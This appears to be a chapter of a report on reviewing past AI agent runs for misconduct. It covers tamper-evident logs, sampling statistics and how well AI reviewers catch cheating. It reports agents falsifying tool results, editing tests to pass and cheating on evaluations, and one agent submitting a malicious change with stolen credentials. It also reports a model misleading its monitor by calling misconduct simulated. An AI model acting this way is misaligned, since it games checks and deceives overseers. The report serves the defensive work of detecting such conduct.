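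1. The digest of entry 4, to calculate the digest for entries 3 and 4.
2. The digest for entries 1 and 2, to calculate the digest for entries 1 to 4.
3. The digest for entries 5 to 8, to calculate the root.

If the result matches the root that the company published earlier, entry 3 was in the log at that time and nobody has changed it since. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log of one million entries (about 2^20) needs about 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

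In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach built a log of this type that can also be used to prove that today's version contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. This would prevent a company from replacing its whole log with an altered one without being detected, provided that someone had kept yesterday's root. For a log of 80 million events, they calculated that proving the presence of a randomly chosen event might take 800 megabytes with a classic hash chain, compared with 3 kilobytes in their prototype.

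This suits look-back reviews. The billing company could put the digest of each finished transcript into a tree and give the root to an outside auditor every day. If the auditor later asked for 50 transcripts, the company could prove that each was unchanged without revealing the other 11,950. If the company deleted old transcripts for privacy reasons but kept their digests, it could still prove that the remaining ones were unchanged.

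Some of OpenAI's agents also protected their messages with digital signatures. On July 13, agents using 19 different names published keys for checking the signatures, and they signed 429 messages by the end of the day. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key wrote a message and that nobody has changed it since. The investigators can therefore be more confident about the wording of those 429 messages than about the rest of the board, but the signatures don't show whether what the agents wrote was correct.

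### Why an unchanged record can still be false

No tamper-evident log can show whether an entry was true when it was recorded, or reveal a run that nobody recorded. If an agent makes a failed test look like a pass before the result reaches the log, the software will calculate a valid digest of the false entry. All 96 of the transcripts with falsified tool calls could have passed such a check.

| Problem | Can a tamper-evident log detect it? | Can a record from another system detect it? |
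|---|---|---|
| Nobody logged the run | No | Yes, if the run left a trace there |
| Someone deleted or changed an entry later | Yes, if a trusted copy of the digest exists | Often |
| The entry was false from the start | No | Yes, if the other system recorded the real event |

The operator's first defense is to store the log where the agent can't alter it. The scaffold should send each event, as it happens, to a service that accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions, and the agent's container should hold no credentials for changing that service's settings. Then an agent that takes over its container can't rewrite the record of what it did earlier, and a container reset can't erase that record. OpenAI recorded the agents' activity through a separate route, which is probably why their edits to local files did so little harm.

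But the service still depends on what the scaffold sends it. To detect false entries, the operator needs at least two independent records of the same event, made by systems the agent can't corrupt in one step. In the billing case, the transcript might record that the agent ran all the invoice tests and that they passed. A log kept by the host machine, outside the container, could show that the test program never started. The code repository could show that the agent had changed the expected value a minute earlier.

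Two records can agree without being independent. If the company rents its model, the provider may have its own log of every request, including the tool results that the scaffold sent to the model. Investigators can use that log to check whether someone later altered the company's copy. But if a tool result was false when the model received it, both logs will contain the same false text. A host log and a network log are also not very independent if someone can change both with one administrator password.

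Reviewers should check the transcripts against other records in both directions. They can randomly sample file changes from the repository and look for each one in the transcripts, as the investigators did with the message board. This reveals missing or incomplete transcripts. They can also sample tool calls from the transcripts and look for their effects in the host log or the repository, which can reveal false entries.

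Reviewers can also use the first comparison to estimate how much is missing from both records. Suppose the transcripts show 190 changes to test files and the repository shows 160, because the agent discarded some changes before saving them there. Reviewers find 152 of the repository's 160 changes, or 95%, in the transcripts. If the transcripts contain 95% of all changes, the total is about 190 ÷ 0.95 = 200. The two records together show 190 + 160 − 152 = 198 distinct changes, so about two are probably missing from both.

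This estimate works only if a change missing from one record is no more likely than any other change to be missing from the second. An agent that hides a change from the transcript may well hide it from the repository too, and then the estimate will be too low. The method can reasonably measure accidental loss, but it can't rule out concealment.

For many old runs, the company will have no second record to check the transcript against. The containers are gone, and the host may have kept no log of what ran inside them. Reviewers can still use these transcripts, but they should mark any finding that rests on a transcript alone. If a transcript shows the agent editing a test, the agent is unlikely to have invented the edit, because it would be incriminating itself. Reviewers should be more cautious about a transcript that shows only honest work, especially if the agent had the access and skill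 to falsify it.

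## How many past runs must be checked before more misbehavior can be ruled out?

Once the billing company trusts its transcripts, it has to decide how many to read. Suppose a program picks 300 at random from the 12,000 or so that nobody has read, and reviewers find no misconduct in any of them. This result limits how many of the rest can plausibly contain misconduct, though it doesn't show that all of them are clean.

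If a share p of the runs is bad, a randomly chosen run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n such runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, the limit is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n for any sample of more than about 30 runs, which gives 1% here. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Even after reading 300 clean runs, the company could still have about 120 bad ones.

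If 1% or more of the past runs contained misbehavior, a sample of 300 would come out clean no more than about 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that a clean sample gives a 95% chance that the true share is below 1%.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues used the rule to warn surgeons about small studies of keyhole operations. None of the studies they checked reported a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the study, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

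If the reviewers find a bad run, the upper limit on the share of bad runs rises. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, reprinted from an accountants' audit guide, gives a limit of 1.6% for one bad item in a sample of 300 and 2.1% for two. To lower the limit from 1% to 0.1%, the company would need to read 3,000 runs instead of 300 and find no bad ones.

### Rare sabotage

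A limit of 1% is useful for test-gaming, which an agent may repeat hundreds of times. But an agent might sabotage work only a few times. If 10 runs in 10,000 are bad, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any of them.

If reviewers read a fraction f of the runs, chosen at random, they miss any particular bad run with probability 1 − f and all ten bad runs with probability about (1 − f)^10. They must read about 26% of the runs to reduce the chance of missing all ten to 5%. The table gives the exact numbers for a population of 10,000 runs.

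| Bad runs among 10,000 | Runs to read for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 5 | 4,507 |
| 2 | 7,764 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

If only one run is bad, the chance of drawing it equals the share of runs that reviewers read. They must therefore read 95% of the runs to have a 95% chance of drawing it, whether there are 1,000 runs or a million. Auditors have long had tables for such calculations. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a US government guide, lists the chance of finding at least one error in populations of 500 and 600.

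A random sample would have had to include about 55,400 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review to have a 95% chance of containing at least one of the six bad ones. Reviewers who found one bad run would still have to search for the others. In the 10,000-run example, reading 2,588 runs would turn up an average of only 2.6 of the ten bad ones.

### Missed cases and missing transcripts

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer recognizes every bad run. A reviewer with sensitivity s flags only that share of them, so a sample with no flags gives a weaker limit:

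limit = 3 / (n × s)

If the reviewers catch 60% of bad runs, 300 runs without a flag give an upper limit of 1.7% on the rate of bad runs instead of 1%, and getting back to 1% takes 500 runs without a flag. The company has to measure what share of bad runs its reviewers catch, because if it guesses too high, the limit it reports will be too low.

Even reading every run can't rule out more misbehavior, because reviewers can miss it. Auditors distinguish the risk of drawing an unlucky sample from nonsampling risk, which includes failing to notice a false entry in a document they have examined. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, warns in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that an auditor can check every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement. If one run in 10,000 is bad and reviewers catch 60% of the bad runs they read, they have a 40% chance of missing it even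 after reading all 10,000. A second reading by someone else would reduce that to 16%, but only if the second reader's chance of missing a bad run is still 40% when the first reader has missed it.

Sometimes the program picks a run whose transcript is missing. Reviewers shouldn't replace it with another run, since the transcript may be missing for a reason connected to the misbehavior. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, solved the same problem for election audits, where officials sometimes can't find a ballot listed in their records. The auditors treat the missing ballot as the one that would cast the most doubt on the reported result. If three of the billing company's 300 transcripts are missing and the other 297 are clean, the reviewers would count three bad runs, and the limit would rise to 2.6%.

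The method also works when the list may be incomplete, as long as the true number of runs has a known upper limit. Suppose the company lists 12,000 runs, but its bill for computing time shows that there could have been up to 12,100. The program picks numbers from 1 to 12,100, and any number above 12,000 counts as a bad run. Bañuelos and Stark proved for election audits that auditors need to assume the worst only about the missing ballots they happen to pick, rather than about every ballot that might be missing.

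### Ten runs from the same environment

Runs in the same task environment tend to resemble each other. If a faulty test led the agent to cheat in one run, it probably did so in several others, and if one run is clean, the others probably are too. So if the company picks 30 environments at random and reads ten runs from each, the tenth run from an environment adds much less information than the first. Reading several runs per environment does save time, because a reviewer has to learn how each new environment works.

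Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, r. At 0, one run gives no hint about the others in its environment, and at 1, they are all alike. With m runs from each environment, the sample is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent runs:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 300 runs in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55 runs. The limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If the reviewers also catch only 60% of bad runs, it rises to 9.2%, which is about 1,100 of the company's 12,000 runs.

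Lindeman and Stark (2012) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* that 100 ballots picked individually at random can be almost as informative as every ballot from 100 randomly chosen precincts. Likewise, if reviewers pick an agent's runs individually at random from the full list, the rule of three holds no matter how similar the runs are, because each is picked separately. Reviewers who sample by environment have to estimate how strongly misbehavior is correlated between runs in the same environment. They need to use environments where they know the agent misbehaved, because every run in a clean sample has the same result and so can't show whether bad runs would have come in groups.

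### Reading more of the risky runs

When reviewers sample runs purely at random, most of the runs they read are routine. In stratified sampling, they divide the runs into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. They can then read more runs from the groups they worry about and still estimate the rate of misbehavior across all runs.

Suppose the billing company divides its 12,000 runs into three groups:

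| Group | Runs | Read | Bad runs found | Weight | Estimated bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the payment code | 200 | 200 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Had a faulty test | 1,800 | 300 | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| Routine | 10,000 | 300 | 3 | 33.3 | 100 |

The weight is 1 divided by a run's chance of selection. The program picked one in six of the runs with a faulty test, so each bad run found there counts as six. Adding up the last column gives an estimated 194 bad runs, or 1.6% of the total. The reviewers found 22 bad runs among the 800 they read, or 2.75%. Applying that rate to all the runs without weights would have given an estimate of 330, which is 70% too high, because the program sampled most heavily from the groups where misbehavior was most common.

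Anthropic used similar weights to estimate how often Mythos 5 excused misconduct in certain computer-use tasks by saying the misconduct was simulated. It graded samples from families of tasks and weighted each family's result by its number of training episodes. The estimate was 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late.

Large weights make an estimate unstable. More than half of the 194 estimated bad runs come from three that reviewers found in the routine group. The exact 95% interval for three bad runs in a sample of 300 is about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the routine group could contain from about 20 to 290 bad runs. If the company wants a more precise total, it should read more routine runs next, even though they are the least likely to contain misconduct.

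The method requires every run to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If a reviewer opens a transcript because its title looks odd, nobody can say how many other runs it represents. The company should put such runs, and any that reviewers picked for their high priority scores, in a separate group with a weight of 1, then draw the random sample from the rest.

### Checking the discard pile

In most large reviews, a program or AI model screens the runs first, and people read only the ones it flags. Lawyers do something similar when a court orders a company to hand over the relevant documents from millions of emails. To check what the screening missed, they read a random sample of the documents it set aside. They call this an elusion test, and the share of set-aside documents that are relevant is the elusion rate.

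A low elusion rate can hide a poor search. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give the example of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software selects 100,000 documents, and 55,000 of those are relevant. It discards the other 900,000, and 5% of those are relevant too. An elusion rate of 5% may sound good, but 5% of 900,000 is 45,000, so the search missed 45% of the relevant documents. To calculate a screen's sensitivity, reviewers therefore need counts from both piles:

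sensitivity = bad runs flagged / (bad runs flagged + estimated bad runs in the discard pile)

The estimate becomes imprecise when relevant documents are rare. In another of the paper's examples, reviewers find ten relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 discarded ones, which puts the sensitivity at 67%, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 83%. Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend hiding the screen's decisions from the people reading the sample. Afterward, these readers can look at where they disagreed with the screen and correct real mistakes, as long as they log each change. For an agent review, the company could mix flagged and discarded runs in one queue, so that reviewers don't expect every run to be clean.

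A patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how elusion tests can mislead. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents its search had set aside and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. It then ran one new search term that O2COOL had suggested and found 28 more documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro, the special master whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, calculated in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) that about 530 relevant documents might remain in the pile, which had by then grown to 662,502. Favro took the 28 documents as a reason to question the test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search term.

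The order was sensible, but the 28 missed documents aren't good evidence that the sample was faulty. A random sample of that size had only about an 11% chance of including any of them. The rate was low partly because the pile was so large, and Favro noted that it probably included hundreds of thousands of emails that nobody needed to collect. An agent operator can get a similarly reassuring rate by adding thousands of harmless runs to its review, so it should report the estimated number of missed runs as well as the rate.

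A large developer may have to check a very large number of runs. The first screen in Anthropic's wider search set aside some 472 million transcripts. If reviewers drew 3,000 of them at random and all were clean, the upper limit on the share of bad transcripts would be 0.1%, which still allows about 472,000 bad ones. To rule out as few as ten, reviewers would have to read about 122 million.

Those figures reflect only what could be inferred from the sample. The true number of missed break-ins is probably far below 472,000, because a transcript with no sign of internet access is very unlikely to contain a break-in over the internet. But that conclusion depends on understanding how the screen works, and reading 3,000 transcripts would not be enough to support it.

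### Finding four known incidents again

Another way to check a search is to see whether it finds incidents the company already knows about. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, but four is a small sample. A search with a sensitivity of 47% would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half of all incidents.

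Even 47% may be too optimistic for other kinds of incident. All four incidents took place in one supplier's exercises, so they are less informative than four unrelated cases. Earlier searches had also found all four, and incidents found by one search may be easier than average for another to find.

To show with 95% confidence that a search catches at least 90% of bad runs, a company would need to test it on 29 known bad runs and have it catch all of them. Few companies have that many real cases, so most would have to create some, for example by inserting misconduct into copies of ordinary transcripts. The result would then apply only to misconduct similar to what they inserted.

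### Estimating what two searches missed

If two teams search the same runs independently, a method called capture-recapture can estimate how many bad runs neither team has found. Biologists use it to count animals. The same calculation estimates how many file changes are missing from both the transcripts and the repository.

Suppose one team finds 40 bad runs and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, so it seems to find about half of all bad runs. If its 30 are half of the total, there are about 60:

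estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The teams have found 50 different bad runs between them, so about ten are probably still undiscovered, for a total of about 60. This estimate depends heavily on how many bad runs both teams found. If they had only five in common, the estimated total would be 240, and if they had none, the total couldn't be estimated.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the company actually has 120 bad runs, but 60 contain a subtle flaw that neither team can recognize. The teams could still find 40 and 30, with 20 in common, and estimate a total of 60. Their agreement would look reassuring, but they would have missed 70 bad runs rather than the ten implied by their estimate.

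AI reviewers can easily miss the same things. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because, after reading the model's chain of thought, it treated everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%. If both teams used monitors that read the chain of thought, both might miss the same runs. It would be better for one team to read full transcripts and the other to see only actions and file changes, with neither seeing the other's results until both have finished.

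The searches can also be too different. If one team looks only for edited tests and the other only for stolen passwords, they will find few cases in common, and the estimate of total cases will be much too high. Reviewers should therefore estimate each kind of misconduct separately. Even then, the result is better read as a minimum, because cases that both searches tend to miss can make it too low.

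### Lessons from financial and election audits

Financial auditors use discovery sampling when they expect a problem to be rare but serious. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, they choose a confidence level and the highest error rate they would accept, then draw a sample large enough to test for that rate. If the sample contains no errors, they conclude that the rate is below the limit. A memo from DCAA, the agency that audits US defense contractors, sets the confidence level at 90%. At that level, the 3 in the rule of three drops to about 2.3, so 230 items without an error are enough for a limit of 1%.

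If the true rate is at or above the threshold, the sample will probably include at least one bad item, but the method works only if the auditor recognizes it. A dishonest employee can defeat the method by forging an invoice that looks genuine, or by submitting so few false invoices that the rate stays under the threshold. A saboteur could likewise hide flaws well or plant only one.

A risk-limiting audit checks whether the reported winner of an election actually won. Under the definition in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), an audit with a 10% risk limit has at least a 90% chance of correcting the result if the reported winner is wrong. Auditors draw ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they don't find it, they count every ballot by hand. Lindeman and Stark say the guarantee holds whatever caused the wrong result, including deliberate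 fraud in the counting.

Lindeman and Stark calculate that such an audit could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California by checking about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast. Obama won 61.1% of the vote, so more than a tenth of the ballots would have had to be wrong to change the winner, and errors that common are easy to find. If the winner had received 52%, the expected number would have been 3,860. Checking 97 transcripts wouldn't necessarily be enough to clear an agent, because a single act of sabotage would change the conclusion, just as a single ballot could change the result of an election decided by one vote.

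An adversary can defeat a risk-limiting audit by changing the paper ballots, because even a full hand count would then give the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, the audit "might be mere theater." *SOBA* (2011), which describes a method of auditing individual ballots, recommends declaring no outcome when that evidence is lacking. The equivalent for an agent review would be to report no limit if the transcripts fail the checks for completeness and tampering. Otherwise, a company could publish a limit of 1% based on 300 transcripts that the agent had falsified.

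The rule for moving to a full count is also worth copying. Suppose the billing company reads 300 runs and finds one bad one, which puts the limit at 1.6%. If it read another 173 and they were all clean, the standard calculation would put the limit back at 1%. But this gives the company a second chance to pass, which raises its chance of passing when 1% of runs are bad from 5% to about 7.5%. Election auditors avoid this with formulas designed for checking the result after every ballot. The company can use such a formula, or decide beforehand how many runs it will read and what finding would make it read more.

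How far the review should extend depends on the kind of misbehavior found as well as the amount. The PCAOB tells auditors that discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader inquiry than discovering an error. If the one bad run contains deliberate sabotage, the company should search for others like it rather than treat it as one case in 300.

### When to read everything

Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should individually examine any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one that could by itself contain a misstatement larger than they can tolerate. An operator can turn this into a rule by deciding how many bad runs it could tolerate missing in each group.

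If the operator can tolerate at most three undetected bad runs, it should read the whole group. Reviewers would have to read 53% of the group to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of four bad runs, even if they recognized every bad run they read, so sampling would save less than half the work. If the operator can tolerate many more, it should sample. For the same 95% chance in a large group, the number of runs to read is about three times the group's size, divided by both the smallest number of bad runs the operator needs to rule out and the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of bad runs they recognize when they read them).

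The billing company might decide that it can't accept even one bad run among the 200 that changed its payment code. It would then have two people read each of those runs independently. For the other 11,800, where a bad run might mean an invoice that is wrong by a cent, the company might want to rule out 118 or more bad runs. With a sensitivity of 60%, it would need to check 3 × 11,800 ÷ (118 × 0.6), or 500, runs chosen at random.

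Sampling is not enough when a group of runs is too large to read in full and one missed flaw could cause serious harm. For example, if one planted flaw among 100,000 code changes could shut down a hospital, no sample small enough to read would rule it out. The operator can run an automated search on all 100,000 changes, but the search may miss the flaw too, so the operator would still have to test the code itself or replace it.

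## How well do AI reviewers find misbehavior in transcripts?

How well AI models find misbehavior will largely determine whether the billing company's review catches 60% of bad runs or 90%, because people can't read 12,000 transcripts closely. Skimming them at 12 minutes each would take one person more than a working year. Reading every word would take about 30 working years, if a typical transcript has 75,000 words and people read 250 words a minute.

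The transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face were much longer, often many millions of tokens each. Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol so that they could get through about 1,300 transcripts in six days. They estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free.

### From keywords to human reading

An automated review usually starts with a simple filter, such as a keyword search. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe models that did unexpectedly badly on security exercises. To see whether the models had refused to try, the researchers searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. Keyword filters work better on things with a fixed form,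 such as a file name, a web address or a standard error message. With a keyword filter, the billing company could easily find every command that changed a test file, but not every function written to return only the answer a test expects.

Next, an AI model reads the transcripts that pass the filter, or all of them, and applies written criteria. The company's criteria might be to flag any change that makes a test easier to pass, unless the task or the rounding policy called for it, with examples of changes to flag and changes to allow. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long transcripts into pieces, since models tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text. However, misconduct spread over several pieces may look harmless in each one. Dubois and colleagues also recommend making the model cite the lines it relied on, so that a person can check its findings quickly, since AI reviewers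 sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

If there are many flags, software can group similar ones (clustering). Anthropic did this with training episodes in which Claude Mythos 5 had argued its way around a constraint. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model had reasoned that the tests wouldn't check, and in 15.5% it had guessed what the answer key said. People can then read a few examples from each group instead of hundreds of near-duplicates. They should also look at the small groups, because a rare kind of misconduct may be the most serious.

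People then read the flagged passages with some of the surrounding text, correct the criteria where the model misapplied them, and run the search again.

Free software now handles much of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Inspect Scout with the company Meridian Labs, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Inspect Scout runs keyword and AI searches, collects citations and compares the results with human judgments. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, lets users search for a behavior described in ordinary words and groups the results. Docent's developers found that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, had displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could reveal to the model that it was being tested.

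AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, an early study, shows what such tools do well. It covers 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, from nine models attempting 71 security exercises. AISI wanted to know whether low scores reflected a lack of ability. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, stating in about 30% of their messages that the task couldn't be solved.

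These behaviors are fairly easy to recognize because the agent usually announces them. Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner correctly sorted 99% of 400 test samples into four categories. Cheating is harder to find, since the same action can be honest in one task and dishonest in another.

### CAISI's search of its own past tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, has searched its old test logs for cheating. It had collected the logs for other purposes, so this was close to a look-back review. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman report the share of logs in which an agent succeeded by cheating, and CAISI breaks the cases down by model:

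| Test | How agents cheated | Models | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security exercises) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up a newer version of the code | o3 (2) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just to pass the tests | o4-mini (5) | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o | 4.8% |

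Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in the Cybench results tried to guess an answer at least once, and none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited test files in eight cases, but the scoring system restored the files before grading. If CAISI had searched only for successful cheats, it would have missed much of the evidence about how these models behave.

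In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three AI reviewers received each transcript along with written criteria, the agent's score and the intended solution. Each reviewer reported any cheating it found, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counted cases where the average confidence was at least 5, and people confirmed each successful cheat. The percentages are lower bounds because the human check removed false alarms but couldn't add cases the AI reviewers had missed.

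CAISI first made its reviewers deliberately overzealous, for example by asking them to flag any internet search, and later narrowed the criteria. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that disagreements among the reviewers helped identify unclear rules. The reviewers also struggled to tell whether an agent had passed, and they flagged legitimate solutions as cheating until CAISI gave them the intended solutions. The billing company could give its reviewers the rounding policy that applied on the day of each run.

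Some false alarms were caused by the task's rules. CAISI had forbidden agents to look up any additional information about a security flaw, though it considered downloading the source code reasonable. Rewriting such rules reduced false alarms.

AISI has since found much more cheating in newer models. In a 2026 study of security tests, cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The two agencies used different models and tasks, so these figures don't show how much CAISI missed.

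### Accuracy on known cases

To measure a reviewer's accuracy, researchers need transcripts for which they already know the right answer. People marked the errors in two 2025 collections of agent runs, TRAIL (148 runs) and Who&When (184 runs). These errors are ordinary mistakes, not misconduct.

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on 126 of the Who&When runs. The methods correctly identified the step that caused the failure in 5% to 45% of runs, compared with 12% for choosing at random. The task is hard partly because several steps may have contributed to a failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that labels for the decisive step are costly and often ambiguous. *RecordRoute* (2026) allows for more than one acceptable answer.

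A test from October 2026 is closer to what the billing company needs. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 169 transcripts of AI research tasks in which an agent had cheated, and asked models to name the commands involved. A typical transcript had over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheat. Claude Opus 5 did best: on average, it found 73% of the cheating commands in a transcript, and 70% of the commands it named were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR's investigators had used, scored 69% and 55%. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had used to reconstruct the attack on its servers, scored 33% and 37%.

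These scores don't translate directly into sensitivity, the share of bad runs a reviewer catches. A reviewer that finds one of three cheating commands has still caught the run, so Opus 5 might catch more than 73% of bad runs. But 41 of the transcripts contained natural cheating that GPT-5.6 Sol had found and people had confirmed, so the test leaves out any natural cheating that GPT-5.6 Sol can't recognize. The researchers inserted the cheating in the other 128. Every transcript contained cheating, so the test also can't measure how often a model would flag an honest run.

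*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) did include honest runs, 249 out of 517. Its score balances missed cheats against false alarms. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several side by side. GPT-5.2 is an older model, but the technique is easy to copy. The billing company could show a reviewer ten attempts at similar bug fixes together, so that an unusual change to a test stands out.

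Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain enough information for any reviewer to tell whether the agent misbehaved. In an experiment in *BenchShield* (2026), an AI reviewer received the task description, the transcript and the result, but no records from the machine that ran the test. It missed 65% of the cheats and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is less accurate than random guessing. These figures come from a majority vote over three attempts by the same model, so repeating the review didn't solve the problem. The researchers determined which runs were bad using other evidence, including the grader's source code and records of how it had reached the score.

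AI reviewers can also miss more in long transcripts. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven AI monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on short sessions did not predict this, so an operator has to test reviewers on transcripts as long as the ones they will review.

### Errors in real investigations

METR's investigators found that their AI analysts often made errors that a person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided. One analyst missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported several made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

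The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labeled it routine diagnostics. The AI analyst that summarized this didn't make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to check, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

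GPT-5.6 Sol was a questionable choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They also worried that reading about agents helping one another cheat might make it more likely to cover for them. But without AI, they could not have investigated so much material in the time they had.

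Some of their counts depended heavily on the wording of the criteria. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had clearly shown interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%. Another search for agents that had considered alerting a person to the misconduct returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

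Anthropic's monitor failed in a related way when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated, and it would probably have missed the malicious package. Hiding Mythos 5's reasoning from the monitor helped in that case. But in the incident involving the internal research model, the monitor flagged only the reasoning, where the model had noticed and described the harm, and not the tool calls or their results. Without the reasoning, it would probably have missed that incident.

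### Ten bad runs in a million

Even a reviewer much better than these would struggle to find very rare misconduct. Suppose 10 of a million runs are bad, and a reviewer catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

- bad runs flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- good runs flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 = about 10,000

Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct, and people would need about 2,000 hours to check all 10,000 or so flags at 12 minutes each. If 1% of the runs were bad instead, the same reviewer would flag 9,500 bad runs and 9,900 good ones, so almost half the flags would be correct. A reviewer that is useful for finding common test-gaming can therefore be nearly useless for finding rare sabotage.

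An operator can partly control the false positive rate by setting how suspicious a run must look before the reviewer flags it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), which studies monitoring during training, limits the rate to 5%. It sets the threshold separately for each reviewer and environment, since different models use different parts of a ten-point scale. In a search of a million runs, a 5% rate would mean 50,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce them, but the reviewer would also miss more bad runs.

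For half the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.001%. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a reviewer is that accurate would take more than 300,000 good runs without a false alarm.

A second screen can greatly reduce the number of runs people have to read. If another AI reviewer with the same accuracy checked the 10,000 flagged runs, and its errors were independent of the first reviewer's, about nine bad runs and 100 good ones would remain. People could read those in about 22 hours. But the two reviewers will probably make some of the same errors. If half of the false alarms come from runs that look bad to any AI reviewer, about 5,000 will remain.

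### Correcting the count

A count of flagged runs includes some good runs and leaves out some bad ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, adjusts for both. It uses the reviewer's sensitivity and its specificity, which is the share of good runs that it correctly leaves unflagged:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

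Suppose an AI reviewer flags 3% of the billing company's 12,000 runs, and in tests its sensitivity was 80% and its specificity was 98%. The estimated true rate of misbehavior is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%, which is about 154 bad runs. The reviewer would have caught about 123 of them and missed 31, and the other 237 of the 360 flagged runs would be false alarms.

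The corrected estimate is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the specificity is 97%, false alarms alone could explain all the flags, and the estimate falls to zero. If it is 99%, the estimate rises to 2.5%, or about 300 runs. Distinguishing these cases takes many test runs. A company that tested its reviewer on 500 good runs and saw ten false alarms would estimate a specificity of 98%, with a 95% interval of about 96.4% to 99%. The correction is therefore of little use when the true rate of misbehavior is far below the false positive rate.

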